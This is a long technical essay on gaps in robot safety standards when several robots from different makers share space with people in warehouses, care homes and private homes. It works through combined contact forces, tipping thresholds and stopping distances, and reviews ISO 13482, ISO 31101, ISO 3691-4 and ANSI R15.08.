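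A problem arises when the two sides of the body have different force limits. A robot behind the person may push on the back with up to 210 N, while the limit for the chest is 140 N. If the robot in front has stopped with its brakes on, it won't give way, so the robot behind can press the person's chest against it with up to 210 N, minus whatever force the person's feet resist. The force on the chest can then exceed its limit by up to 50%, even though the force on the back is within its limit.

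An assessor who checks only where each robot pushes would miss this. When two robots squeeze a person, the safe rule is to apply the lower of the two limits to both sides. An integrator who knows where both robots stand can easily apply this rule.

### Two pushes against a wall

Adding the forces is correct when both robots push the same way. Suppose one robot presses on a person's chest with 140 N and another presses on the abdomen with 110 N, while the person stands with their back to a wall. Each contact is exactly at its limit. The wall has to resist both pushes:

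force on the back = 140 + 110 = 250 N

The 250 N load is 40 N above the 210 N limit for the back if one area of the back carries all of it. The actual force there could be lower, because the feet take some of the load through friction and the person may touch the wall at both the shoulder blades and the lower back. If those two places shared the 250 N equally, each would carry 125 N.

A force of 250 N spread over 100 square centimetres of back produces an average pressure of 2.5 N/cm², well below the limits of 160 and 210 N/cm² for the back and shoulders, so pressure readings would not give a warning. The separate force limit exists for this kind of broad contact.

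When one robot presses a person against a wall, the forces on the person's front and back are equal, so the tester can measure the front to get both. With two robots, a front measurement doesn't give the force at the back, so the tester would need another instrument between the person and the wall, with both robots pushing at once. An integrator could instead calculate the total from the two limits and lower one robot's force setting. Cutting the push on the chest to 100 N would reduce the total to 210 N.

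Both robots might also press on the same part of the chest from the front. DGUV's table gives a limit of 140 N for the chest region but doesn't specify whether it applies to each contact or to their combined force. If the contacts are close together, the cautious reading is that it applies to the combined force, because two contacts of 140 N each would put 280 N on the ribs underneath.

### Standing in the way of recoil

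As in the example of the resident nudged in the chest, a second robot standing behind a person can turn a bump from the first robot into a clamp without pushing. The sustained force on the chest must then stay within 140 N, rather than the 280 N allowed for a transient contact, even though the first robot is moving exactly as before.

The first impact may also be harder. The earlier calculation gave a peak of 280 N at 0.36 m/s, assuming the torso could move away. If the torso can't move, the reduced mass rises from 24 kg to the robot's full 60 kg, and the same speed produces about 440 N. Keeping the peak at 280 N would require slowing the robot to about 0.23 m/s. The 440 N figure is an upper estimate because a person squeezed against a robot has some give on both sides.

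How much a contact test already accounts for a second robot depends on the method. DGUV's 2017 guidance has testers fix the instrument in place even when they measure a bump in open space, so the measured peak force is that for a person who can't recoil. However, for such a bump the tester judges only the peak and disregards the steady force afterwards, on the assumption that the person will dodge. A second robot behind the person may prevent this, so the steady force matters most in that case.

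Other methods account for the body's recoil from the start. The movable instrument and the speed calculation both assume that the body is free to move. DGUV's later instrument is fixed, but its users can adjust the readings for the body's inertia and posture. These methods are more realistic for a single robot in open space. They are also the most affected by a second robot, because they permit higher speeds on the assumption that the body can move away, and the second robot may block that movement.

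### Holding someone without hurting them

Suppose two robots each have a gripper closed around one of a person's wrists. The force limit for the lower arm is 160 N, and each robot may be gripping with far less. A loosely closed gripper can hold a wrist with almost no force until the person pulls, because the person's hand won't fit through the gap. Both contacts would pass the test even though the person can't leave.

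The limits cover pain and injury, not freedom of movement. DGUV's table doesn't set a maximum duration either, so a hold that passes after one second also passes after an hour. The Mainz subjects, by contrast, had a button that ended the contact at the first sign of pain.

DGUV deals with escape separately. It requires a means of release, such as the brake switch at the pump bench, and lists the lack of one among the hazards that a workplace assessment should cover. It also says that if some clamping is unavoidable, it should affect only the arms and hands. This is sensible advice for one robot, because a person with one trapped arm can reach the switch with the other. If two robots each hold one arm, the person can't do that, even if both installations followed the advice.

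A useful test for this case would check whether a person held by both robots can still get free, not how much force the robots apply. The person might, for instance, give a spoken command that both robots obey or pull on grippers that open in response.

### Staying on one's feet

A standing person can lose their balance at forces well below the contact limits. Take an adult of 75 kg, whose weight is about 735 N, and suppose that their centre of mass is 10 cm in front of the back of their heels. If a robot pushes steadily backwards on the chest at a height of 1.3 m, the person starts to tip when

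F × 1.3 m = 735 N × 0.10 m, or F ≈ 57 N

This is a rough figure for someone who neither leans into the push nor takes a step. Even so, one robot pushing at the chest's limit of 140 N exerts about two and a half times that force. The person has to step back, and may fall if a chair is in the way. DGUV requires that the robot not knock the operator over but gives no number for this, and the contact test can't show whether a person would fall because its instrument is fixed to a rigid stop.

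Here a second robot can change the outcome even if both robots are weak. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, explain that the 50 N limit for ISO's Class I robots applies per manipulator, which in practice means per arm. The manufacturer measures the highest downward and sideways clamping force of each arm. They add that 50 N is below the pain limits for every part of the body studied. This is true of the published limits, the lowest of which is 65 N, for the face. But while the adult in this example would stay standing if one such arm pushed at 50 N, two arms pushing the same way, even if they belonged to the same robot, would tip them over.

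Whether two pushes tip a person over depends on their direction as well as their size. Two pushes of 50 N at right angles combine to about 71 N, which is still enough to tip this person. Two opposite 50 N pushes at the same height cancel out, but if one robot suddenly stops pushing and moves away while the other is still pushing, the person may fall towards the gap. A protective stop that makes one robot back off could therefore cause a fall, so the two robots would need to release the person together.

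### Children and older people

The Mainz group tested only people aged 18 to 66. Muttray and colleagues saw no need to adjust the limits for age in this range, since the thresholds rose slightly with age if they changed at all. But half the subjects were younger than 32. The group also excluded people with osteoporosis or clotting disorders and anyone taking blood thinners. These conditions and medicines are common in old age and make a given squeeze more likely to break a bone or leave a large bruise. The researchers warned that their results don't apply to people who are ill.

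Some later studies had an even narrower group of subjects. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 Korean men at 15 points on the body. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* compared three sizes of contact surface on 11 men. These samples suit a standard written for working adults but are a weak basis for one covering a home with a toddler and a grandmother.

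For children, body size may be a bigger problem than pain thresholds. A gripper at the height of an adult's abdomen is roughly level with a six-year-old's face. A 110 N push that just passes for the adult exceeds the 65 N limit for the face, which has no higher allowance for brief bumps. Children are also easier to push over. By the same calculation as for the adult, a 20 kg child whose centre of mass is 7 cm in front of the back of the heels would start to tip if a robot pushed with about 17 N at a height of 80 cm.

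The evidence on pain is also limited to one contact at a time. In the Mainz study, a single plunger pressed on one point until the person felt pain, then withdrew before the next measurement. The results don't show whether two contacts, each just below the pain threshold, would hurt together. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with two plungers, starting with points in the same body region, where the forces are most likely to load the same tissue.

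## Warehouses, hotels and care homes with robots from several makers

Warehouse robots drive around, unlike the two arms at the pump bench, which stay where the integrator put them. A warehouse's robots also arrive in different years and often come from different makers. One warehouse might have driverless pallet trucks from one company, wheeled picking robots with an arm from a second, and two humanoids on trial from a third. A worker walking down the main aisle could meet all of them within a minute.

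No single maker designed the mixture of robots in such a warehouse, but the company that runs the warehouse chose each robot and employs the workers. A hotel or care home with several service robots is in a similar position, except that many of the people there are guests or residents.

### Makers, integrators and users in a warehouse

ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless warehouse vehicles, requires the maker to provide reliable braking, speed control and detection of people in the vehicle's path. LG Electronics (2024) announced that the testing company DNV had certified its low-profile transport robot to the standard, which involved checking the robot's redundant controls and mechanical design. LG uses such robots in factories in Tennessee and Changwon. The same certificate applies in both factories, although they have different aisles and different vehicles operating in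 them.

ISO 3691-4 covers the site as well as the vehicle. A vehicle's route normally needs half a metre of clearance at the sides so that a person can stand out of the way. If an aisle is too narrow, the installer has to treat it as a hazard zone, for instance with lower speeds and warnings, or keep people out. The user then has to maintain those conditions. A second robot can undo them without anyone noticing, for example when a picking robot stops against the shelving and blocks the clearance beside a pallet truck's route.

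The American safety standard for industrial mobile robots, ANSI R15.08, has separate parts for makers, integrators and users. RIA, now part of the automation association A3, published Part 1 for makers in 2020. Part 2 followed in 2023 for integrators, who configure one robot or a fleet for a particular site. Part 3 is for users. The maker's tests under Part 1 can't include a fleet the maker has never seen, so the integrator has to consider how the robots affect each other.

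A second robot can affect people's safety even if it never touches anyone. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a humanoid study group set up by the engineering association IEEE, points out that when the robot and the person are both moving, the safe distance between them depends on their relative speed and on how long the robot takes to reach a safe state.

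Suppose a pallet truck drives at 1.5 m/s, takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1.5 m/s². It travels 0.75 m before braking and another 0.75 m while braking, so it can stop for a person standing 1.5 m away. If a worker backs away from a humanoid and towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, the worker covers 2.4 m in the 1.5 seconds the truck takes to stop, so the truck would have to detect the worker 3.9 m away. If it detects people only at 1.5 m, the two meet in just under half a second, before the truck has begun to brake.

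### Fleet software manages traffic

Operators use fleet software to keep robots out of each other's way. One common interface is VDA 5050, which the German car industry association VDA developed with the machinery association VDMA. It lets a central controller send orders to vehicles from different makers. An order is a route of points and the stretches between them. The controller releases the route a piece at a time, and a vehicle waits at the end of the released part until the controller releases more. The vehicles report their position, battery level and faults to the controller.

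Open-RMF, an open-source system that grew out of hospital robotics in Singapore, coordinates robot fleets that already have their own controllers. It checks their planned routes for conflicts and has the fleets negotiate which robot waits. It can also book lifts and open doors.

Both manage traffic, and neither is a safety function by itself. A safety function is one whose failure immediately increases the risk to people, so it needs proven reliability, such as performance level d. VDA 5050 sends its orders with best-effort delivery, meaning the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived. This is adequate for telling a truck to fetch a pallet, but the truck's own sensors and brakes must be able to stop it in front of a person even when the network is down.

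An integrator might program the fleet software never to send a pallet truck and a humanoid into the same aisle at the same time. Workers would then seldom meet both together, but the risk assessment still has to consider that case. To rely on the separation, the integrator needs something more dependable than fleet software, such as a safety-rated sensor at the end of the aisle that stops the second robot.

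### New standards begin with the single robot

ISO is writing two standards for other mobile robots in industry, and in both it is covering the robot first and integration later. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 26058-1, covers robots that travel on the ground in workplaces where the public has restricted access or none. It excludes industrial trucks, which ISO 3691-4 covers. Part 2 will cover integrating the robots into applications. In June 2026, Part 1 was a working draft whose comment period had closed (ISO stage 20.60).

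The other draft, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is for robots that have to balance actively and could fall over without power. It includes two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots, with any number of arms. It too is "Part 1: Robots" and leaves integration to a Part 2. In June 2026, it was slightly further along of the two drafts, at stage 30.20, meaning the committee had begun its consultation. A wider enquiry among national standards bodies normally comes next.

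The British trade association MTA circulated the reasons for this project in 2025. ISO 3691-4 excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial sites. A humanoid in a warehouse therefore had no suitable ISO standard.

Carole Franklin, A3's director of standards development, told ZDNet Korea that the project was approved in May 2025, with publication planned for around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. Franklin called three years fast for a standard. ISO's catalogue entries give no date for either Part 2.

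The delay matters because Part 2 of ISO 10218 contains most of the standard's clauses on using several robots together. If the new standards follow the same pattern, a maker could have a humanoid certified in 2028, but a warehouse with three of them would still have no ISO standard for using them together. The integrator would have to use the general method of ISO 12100 or borrow from R15.08. Companies are already using these robots, though it is reasonable for ISO to settle what makes one humanoid safe before it deals with groups.

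The robots on a site also fall under different standards. The pallet truck comes under ISO 3691-4, the wheeled picking robot would come under ISO 26058-1 and the humanoid under ISO 25785-1. Both new drafts exclude commercial and industrial floor cleaners, including robotic scrubbers, and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under a person's control. A humanoid that someone steers remotely the whole time would therefore be outside ISO 25785-1.

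### Several humanoids around one worker

The IEEE study group hardly discusses several humanoids around one person, and it mentions other robots mainly in its proposed classification. One scale has a level for robots that interact with other robots, such as those in warehouse fleets, and another has a level for physical interaction between robots. Neither has a level for two robots touching the same person. The closest recommendation is that future standards consider foreseeable interactions with other actors, "both human and robotic", that could change the safety thresholds.

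Prather and Keller describe ISO/TS 15066 as "completely dedicated to single manipulators" and treat suitable contact-force limits for humanoids as unknown. They are discussing the step from one arm on a stable base to a whole humanoid, and two humanoids would be a further step. They also warn that the ISO/TS 15066 limits are meant for planned collaboration and don't automatically cover accidental contact with bystanders, such as a worker passing through the aisle.

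The study group is more concerned about falls. The humanoids in its survey are on average 163 cm tall and weigh 66 kg. ANSI R15.08-1 is the only safety standard the group found that doesn't exclude such robots, and it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base. As an example, the group suggests a zone around the robot whose radius is the robot's height. When a person comes near the zone, the robot would stand almost still, in a pose that would make it fall away from the person if it lost power.

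This works less well with two humanoids. If they stand 3 m apart with a worker halfway between them, the worker is 1.5 m from each and inside both zones. For a worker to stand safely between them, the robots would have to be more than 3.26 m apart, plus some room for the worker's body. Both could lean away from this worker, but if a second worker is behind one of them, that robot may have no clear direction to fall. A falling humanoid could also knock over the other, which a calculation for a single robot would leave out.

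An emergency stop is also harder to plan. At the pump bench, the integrator wanted every stop button to reach both arms. Humanoids can fall when their power is cut, so a site-wide button could bring two of them down on either side of the worker who pressed it. The study group outlines several kinds of stop behaviour, from cutting all power at once to having the robot look around and move to a safe position. An operator with humanoids from two makers needs to know how each one stops and check that they won't both move into the same space.

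### A safety management system for a care home

In a care home, robots share corridors with people who haven't been trained and may not remember instructions. ISO published ISO 31101 for such places in November 2023. Earlier standards addressed robot makers. ISO 31101 was the first international standard on safe operation for businesses that use service robots, according to *New International Standard for Safe Operation of Service Robots* (2023) from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

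The final draft of ISO's *Robotics — Application services provided by service robots* (2023) sets requirements for the "application service provider", the organisation that uses robots to offer a service such as guiding visitors in an airport, carrying goods to hospital patients or delivering food in a restaurant. The provider has to run a safety management system, a set of policies, responsibilities and routines for finding and controlling risks. ISO says the standard isn't meant for product safety, so the robot still has to meet requirements such as those in ISO 13482.

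A care home that uses robotic carts to deliver meals first has to identify what could go wrong and why. METI gives the example of a robot colliding with someone because its brakes are worn or the operator neglected maintenance. The home then assesses the risk, chooses measures to reduce it and trains its staff. The ISO standard also has clauses on informing users, considering third parties such as visitors, preparing for emergencies and dealing with hazardous events. After the carts start running, managers have to keep reviewing how well the system works and improving it.

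Now the home adds a floor-cleaning robot from another maker. In a corridor 1.8 m wide, one stationary robot 60 cm wide leaves 1.2 m free, and a resident with a walking frame 65 cm wide can get past. If the cart and the cleaner stop side by side, they leave only 60 cm and the resident can't get past, even though stopping was the correct behavior for each robot. During a fire alarm, two stationary robots could block an escape route. Prather and Keller mention this kind of hazard, in which the movement of people and robots unintentionally blocks the way in or out.

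Kyoto University Hospital and Nippon Shooter (2025) also found too little separate space when they tried out meal-delivery robots. The hospital already had automatic doors and lifts, but its transport routes overlapped with patients' routes. One aim of the project was to identify the problems of running robots from several makers.

### Whether ISO 31101 covers the robots together

The scope and clause headings of ISO 31101 don't mention assessing several robots together, but the risk assessment clause or the annex of example hazards could mention a second robot. The free preview omits the text of both, and the full standard costs 181 Swiss francs.

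An assessor would probably consider several robots anyway, because the unit of assessment is the service, which can involve any number of robots. Three carts that deliver meals belong to one service, and it would be odd to assess each without considering the other two. The assessment is less certain to include the cleaning robot. Clause 4.3 is about determining the scope of the management system, so the home may be able to treat meals and cleaning as separate services with separate assessments. A sensible home would include both in one assessment, since the robots use the same corridor. The heading on planning changes suggests another chance to catch the problem when the second robot arrives.

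ISO also allows several organisations to meet the requirements jointly, as long as they leave nothing out. This suits a hotel whose own robots deliver room service while a contractor's robots clean the lobby. But each company may check only its own robots, leaving the lift lobby where they meet unchecked because neither sees it as its responsibility.

An organisation can use ISO 31101 to demonstrate conformity to others, so certification is possible in principle. None of the sources examined here mentions an organisation certified to it, though some may exist. A certificate would cover how an organisation manages its robot service, not whether the cart and the cleaner are safe together in every corridor. The standard's headings don't include a contact test or a force limit.

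### The Japanese standard behind it

ISO 31101 began as a Japanese standard, JIS Y 1001. According to *New JIS as Safety Standards for Robot Services Established* (2019), from the Japanese research institute AIST, the original was written for robots in places such as airports and nursing-care facilities, where labour shortages were encouraging their use. Slides published by Japan's Cabinet Office show that ISO 13482, the product standard, covers the designer's protective measures, while JIS Y 1001 covers the service provider's. This matches the division between designer and user in ISO 12100.

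The Japan Robot Association reports that Japan proposed the text that became ISO 31101, and that ISO's robotics committee accepted the project and set up a working group with a Japanese convenor. After ISO published the standard, Japan adopted it as the 2026 edition of JIS Y 1001, dated 23 March, which replaced the 2019 edition and reproduces ISO 31101 without technical changes. A care home that meets the current Japanese standard therefore meets the same technical requirements as one using the ISO text, but a document that refers to the 2019 edition needs checking.

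### What the operator knows and has to do

The warehouse and the care home each have an operator that can list every robot on the site. The operator may not have built or integrated any of them, but it decides which ones to admit and where they may go. It also has duties to the people there that don't depend on who made the robots.

Some of these duties are required by law where workers are concerned. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires employers to ensure their workers' safety in every aspect related to the work. Employers who share a workplace must cooperate, coordinate their protective measures and inform each other of the risks, so the hotel and its cleaning contractor couldn't ignore each other's robots. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious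 physical harm. Neither law sets a limit for the combined force of two robots, so the employer has to judge the danger from the circumstances.

ISO 31101 covers residents and guests, who aren't employees, as users or third parties of the service. Like other ISO standards, it is normally voluntary. A care home also has duties of care to its residents under national law, whether or not it uses robots.

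To assess the cart and the cleaner together, the home needs to know more than which robots are on site. It also needs each robot's stopping distance, its contact force and what it does when it loses power or its network connection. ISO expects suppliers to give the service provider suitable information for use, and the provider to report back what it learns about safety in operation. With two suppliers, these exchanges are separate, so the home may be the only party with both manuals. It then has to notice if one robot retreats to the corner where the other parks.

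Responsibility is harder to assign when the robots also share software. Japan's Digital Agency (2024) studied robots from different services running together and held trials in security, cleaning, food delivery and luggage transport. About fifty pages of its final report cover how to divide responsibility for operating them. If a central controller sends two carts into the same corridor, the software company, a cart maker or the care home that drew the map could be at fault.

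The operator can still prevent many problems without calculating any forces. The warehouse can keep humanoids out of the aisles where pallet trucks run. The care home can clean the corridors outside mealtimes and allow only one robot at a time to help a resident. Someone has to enforce these rules, which is harder at night in the care home, when a single carer may be looking after two floors.

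## Service robots under ISO 13482

The care home's manager can list the robots in the building and ask each supplier for a manual. Most households have nobody in that role, so residents depend more on what the makers did before selling the robots. The main international standard for those makers is ISO 13482.

A product standard can't ensure safety by itself. Nakabo (2019) argues in *A Standard for Safety Management of Personal Care Robots* that safety also depends on how people operate and manage the robot. ISO 31101 now covers operation and management for businesses, but a resident who buys a robot has no safety management system and is unlikely to set one up.

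### What the 2014 edition asks, and of whom

The 2014 edition covers three types of personal care robot. A mobile servant robot moves around and does jobs such as fetching things, a physical assistant robot helps a person to move, and a person carrier robot transports someone. Users may be of any age or ability, and the robot's job may involve contact with them. The standard doesn't apply to industrial or medical robots, toys, military robots, robots that fly or travel on water, or anything faster than 20 km/h.

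ISO places the safety requirements on the robot's manufacturer and supplier. It assigns no role like that of the integrator at the pump bench, who had to assess both arms because they formed one installation. A shop that sells a resident two humanoids from different makers supplies each as a separate robot, and nothing in the public text makes it responsible for the safety of the two together.

BSI's *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots* describes some of the requirements in plain language. Sensors keep the robot inside an allowed "operational space", the robot stops safely when it senses an obstacle, and its top speed depends on its task. A robot that makes its own decisions should make few wrong ones, and those should do little harm. BSI's example is a person carrier that checks whether its passenger is sitting correctly before it sets off.

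The scope of ISO 13482 also includes domestic animals and property, where appropriate, as "safety-related objects". A second robot is somebody's property, so the maker of the first has a reason to stop it from damaging the second. This does not protect the resident from the two robots together.

Some critics think the 2014 edition is too narrow even for one robot. Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard argue in *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (2021) that it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. Their paper is about public spaces, but someone visiting a flat with two robots is also a bystander to both.

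### A second edition in its final stage

In 2024, national standards bodies voted on ISO's draft second edition of the standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024). The draft extends the standard from personal care robots to service robots in general, including professional ones, and covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots. The committee removed the clauses on person carriers, added clauses on cybersecurity, data protection and the use of lifts, and gave wearable robots a long separate clause. The new scope is "limited primarily to human safety" and no longer mentions pets or property.

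ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025, and its catalogue still showed the draft at that stage in June 2026. The European edition was listed for publication on 22 March 2026, but its catalogue entry still said "Not Published" after that date. None of the sources examined here reports publication since then. The 2014 edition, which ISO last reviewed and confirmed in 2020, therefore appears to still be in force. The definitions and clause numbers below come from the 2024 draft and may differ in the final text.

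The revision matters for home humanoids because ISO's separate project on balancing robots is for industrial sites. A3's Carole Franklin told ZDNet Korea that humanoids fall on the boundary between the industrial and service standards, and that the project team is setting its scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. A humanoid in a home still falls under ISO 13482, and the draft revision has clauses on instability during travel, while carrying loads and after a collision.

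### The force of a point on one robot

The draft's public definitions show what a maker is supposed to assess. ISO defines a hazardous force as the "force of a point of a service robot" that creates an unacceptable risk, where the point might be a fingertip or an elbow. The definition assigns the force to the robot that exerts it and doesn't mention the total force on the person.

Suppose two humanoids each push a standing adult backwards with 40 N at chest height. As roughly calculated earlier, an adult can start to tip at about 57 N, so the combined 80 N could knock the person over. Read strictly, neither robot exerts a hazardous force, since 40 N alone would leave the person standing. A looser reading counts both forces as hazardous, because each creates an unacceptable risk when added to the other. The wording allows this looser reading, but it only helps if the manufacturer has considered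 that a second robot might be present.

The strict reading causes trouble even for a single humanoid, since its two hands are two points. The humanoid's maker can solve this by limiting the total for both arms, because it built both. When two robots come from different makers, no single company built both and can limit their total.

The definition of hazardous speed can better account for a second robot's effect, because a note allows the speed to be absolute or relative to "the point of interest". If one robot's hand moves at 0.2 m/s towards a resident while a second robot nudges the resident towards that hand at 0.2 m/s, the relative speed is 0.4 m/s. This doubles the collision force in the simple model for contact limits. A maker who uses relative speed can include this effect without knowing what made the resident move. The definition of hazardous force has no similar note.

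An allowed contact is any contact with the robot "that is permitted by the manufacturer". In the example of the hand on the resident's shoulder and the lean on the back, each maker might permit its own robot's contact, although nobody has considered the two together. A maker could attach a condition to its permission, such as that no other robot is touching the resident. The robot would then need a way to check for contact by other robots, which a touch sensor on its own hand can't detect.

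### Hazard, obstacle or part of the surroundings

A second maker's robot fits most easily into the draft as an object. The draft defines contact as zero distance between the robot and an object in its external environment, including a person. For the first maker, contact therefore includes its humanoid touching the second maker's, but not the second humanoid touching the resident, because the first robot is not involved.

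The second robot can also be a "hazardous obstacle", which ISO defines as an object or obstruction that can cause harm if it comes into contact or collides with the robot. A humanoid standing in a doorway meets this definition if another robot could trip over it and fall on someone. The definition covers harm that starts with contact between the two robots, so it does not apply when they squeeze a person between them without touching each other.

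The danger of a person being caught between two robots could still come under the general definition of a hazard, a potential source of harm, which is broad enough to cover almost anything. Whether ISO 13482 covers it probably depends on Annex A, the list of significant hazards, because the scope refers to the hazards "as described in Annex A". The free preview omits the seven-page annex. If the annex lists this hazard, a maker has to deal with it under ISO 13482. Otherwise, the maker has to use ISO 12100 and identify the hazard without being prompted.

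### Collisions, intended contact and force control

The free preview also omits the requirements and shows only the draft's clause headings and lengths. Clause 4.10.6, "Collisions", takes up about two pages, and clause 4.10.7, "Physical contact during human-robot interaction", about one. Neither heading mentions other robots. The first clause presumably covers unplanned contact, such as a humanoid walking into a resident, and the second covers contact that is part of the task, such as helping the resident out of a chair.

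Most of the neighbouring clauses follow the order of ISO 12100, from design to safeguards to information for the user, and end with verification and validation. If these two clauses do the same, the maker could address a second robot at any of these steps. The manual is the easiest place, since it needs only a sentence telling the resident to keep other robots away during lifting, but it offers the weakest protection because the resident has to read and remember it.

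Clause 6.8, "Force control", must be short, because it shares a page with clauses on three other subjects. A robot's force control can handle some of the combined force from two robots, depending on which way each one pushes.

If a second robot pushes a resident against the first robot's hand, the first robot's sensor measures the squeeze. If the first robot moves its hand back whenever the force passes its limit, it will relieve the squeeze without having to detect that another robot caused it. This only works if the first robot can move back. If it locked its joints instead, the second robot would be pressing the resident against a fixed object.

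When both robots push the resident in the same direction, force control does not limit the combined force. In the 40 N example, each sensor reads a force within its limit, so neither robot eases off. To prevent this, the robots would have to exchange their readings, or each would have to detect that the resident was starting to fall.

The draft's method for deciding how reliable a safety function must be gives a maker another way to account for a second robot. The maker estimates how severe the harm could be, how probable it is, and whether the person could avoid it. A maker who expects a second humanoid to keep the resident from backing away would rate avoidance as less likely, and might then have to meet a stricter reliability requirement for force control. Force control would then fail less often, but the permitted force would stay the same.

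### One controller for several robots

The only heading in the draft that mentions several robots is clause 6.12.4, "Single command device for multiple robots", in the part on user interfaces. A command device is anything that lets an operator or user control the robot, such as a remote control or, presumably, a phone app. The hazard is probably the same mix-up as with the pendants at the pump bench. The clause shares a single page with parts of other clauses, and because it is in the part on user interfaces, it is unlikely to cover the forces that the robots exert.

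The next heading, "Multiple command devices", covers the opposite case, in which several controllers can direct one robot. A resident who controls two humanoids through separate apps fits neither heading. If the resident connects both robots to a smart-home app from a third company, the arrangement matches clause 6.12.4. But the standard is written for the robots' manufacturers and suppliers, and the company that makes the app may be neither.

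Clause 5.12 deals with "unharmonized and uncoordinated motion", which most likely means a powered suit moving out of step with its wearer, since the clause appears in the part on wearable robots. The heading could also describe two humanoids getting in each other's way, but the clause probably doesn't cover that.

Clause 6.11 of the draft covers robots that work with one other kind of machine, the lift, and an annex gives an example of how to test these robots. ISO can write such a clause because a lift has a known door, a known floor level and its own safety standards, which make it much more predictable than a resident's second humanoid.

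### A robot vacuum and a humanoid in one room

The robot most likely to share a home with a humanoid is a robot vacuum cleaner. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), sales of consumer service robots rose by 37% in 2025, while sales of full-size humanoids totaled about 7,000. Humanoid makers should therefore expect their robots to encounter vacuums, though vacuum makers have had much less reason to expect humanoids.

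The two machines also fall under different standards. The 2024 draft excludes cleaning robots covered by three International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards, including IEC 60335-2-2, the appliance standard for vacuum cleaners. The 2014 edition had no such exclusion. A humanoid that also vacuums remains under ISO 13482, because the draft applies to a robot with several intended uses if one is within its scope. By the same rule, a vacuum with an arm that fetches things for the resident might also come under ISO 13482.

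Suppose the humanoid is carrying laundry across the room at 0.8 m/s and needs 0.8 m to stop. The vacuum comes out from under the sofa at 0.3 m/s, on a path that will cross the humanoid's. The humanoid's last chance to start stopping is 0.8 m, or one second, before the crossing point. The vacuum is then still 30 cm short of that point. A humanoid that stops only for objects directly in its way could see a clear floor, keep walking and trip.

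For the humanoid's maker, the vacuum is a hazardous obstacle. The maker could address it under the draft's headings on object sensing and on instability after a collision, and could test the humanoid with a moving vacuum. The vacuum's maker can regard the humanoid's feet as ordinary obstacles, much like chair legs. But even if the vacuum bumps them as gently as its own rules require, it may still knock over a robot that weighs more than 60 kg.

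The resident may also trip. If the vacuum stops behind the resident's heels while the humanoid is helping them out of an armchair, they can't step back to regain their balance. The vacuum adds almost nothing to the force on the resident, so adding up the forces would miss the danger.

If a second humanoid replaces the vacuum, both robots fall under ISO 13482 and both makers have the same list of hazards, but each maker still treats the other's robot as part of the surroundings.

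### Tests and certificates

ISO has published two technical reports to help makers apply the 2014 edition. Neither adds requirements. ISO (2019) is for designers with little experience of risk assessment and explains the requirements for close interaction and contact with people. ISO (2020) describes test methods, including tests of whether a robot stops before a drop in the floor, whether it identifies objects correctly, and how it responds to several command devices at once.

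The manufacturer decides which of these tests to run and with what settings, based on its own risk assessment. ISO also lets the manufacturer add tests that aren't in the report, based on that assessment. If the manufacturer has identified a second robot as a risk, it could therefore design a test with two robots and a dummy. Otherwise, it can run every test with only one robot in the room.

ISO 13482 certificates also apply to individual products. Panasonic's Resyone, a care bed with a section that separates to become a wheelchair, gained one in 2014. A version of Cyberdyne's HAL, a powered suit that supports the lower back of a carer who lifts people, gained one the same year. A carer wearing the suit could well lift a resident off the bed, but the two products were certified separately.

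Japan's version of the standard is JIS B 8445, which the Japan Robot Association (JARA) lists as the counterpart of the 2014 edition. The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) states in its certification guide that the product to be certified is the personal care robot. The guide also refers to standards on electrical equipment, lasers, lamps, batteries and electromagnetic interference, so certification can involve much more than contact with people. It distinguishes continuous production from small runs made to order, but in both cases certification applies to a robot of one design from one maker.

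### Lee's objection to the revision

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision misses the hardest part of home safety. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argues that people and robots continually change each other's behaviour. For example, a resident reaches for the robot's arm, the robot adjusts its grip, and the resident shifts their weight in response. Safety depends on the whole exchange, so an engineer can't establish it by measuring the robot alone.

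Lee accepts that ISO 13482 and its guidance recognise some hazards of this kind, such as unpredictable behaviour and wrong decisions, but objects that there are no binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for the hazards that arise from the relationship. A factory designer can restrict the task, the workspace and the people who enter it. In a home, children, visitors, pets and clutter are normal, so a humanoid that was safe only with healthy adults in tidy rooms would be of little use.

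The magazine's introduction goes further than Lee does and describes the revision as having no limits or test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. That would be too harsh as a description of the whole document, since the 2024 draft has passages on verification and validation for most hazards, a mandatory annex on how well safety functions must perform, and an example method for testing braking distance. The narrower complaint about people and robots working together is harder to dismiss, because the headings of these parts concern what the robot does, and none mentions a test of how a person and a robot affect each other over time. Enforcement depends on laws and contracts, not on the standard itself.

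The standard's history gives Lee some support. In 2014, ISO wrote that future editions might include fuller numerical data for groups such as children, elderly people and pregnant women. The draft's list of main changes doesn't mention such data. The draft still has a footnote, almost unchanged from the first edition, telling designers to consider whether certain measurements from machine safety suit elderly people and children.

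Lee also asks whose way of walking and whose idea of acceptable risk the committee treats as normal. Older adults are often the intended users of care robots, but according to Lee they are not systematically represented in the working groups. The sources examined here include no reply from the ISO committee. The committee could reasonably answer that no agreed test exists yet for this kind of interaction, and that waiting for one would leave makers with a standard from 2014.

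Lee considers one person and one robot, but the argument applies more strongly with two robots. If a resident leans on the arm offered by one humanoid, the second may perceive the change in posture as a fall and move in to help. Testing each robot separately with a person would not produce this sequence.

### A common standard for service and industrial robots

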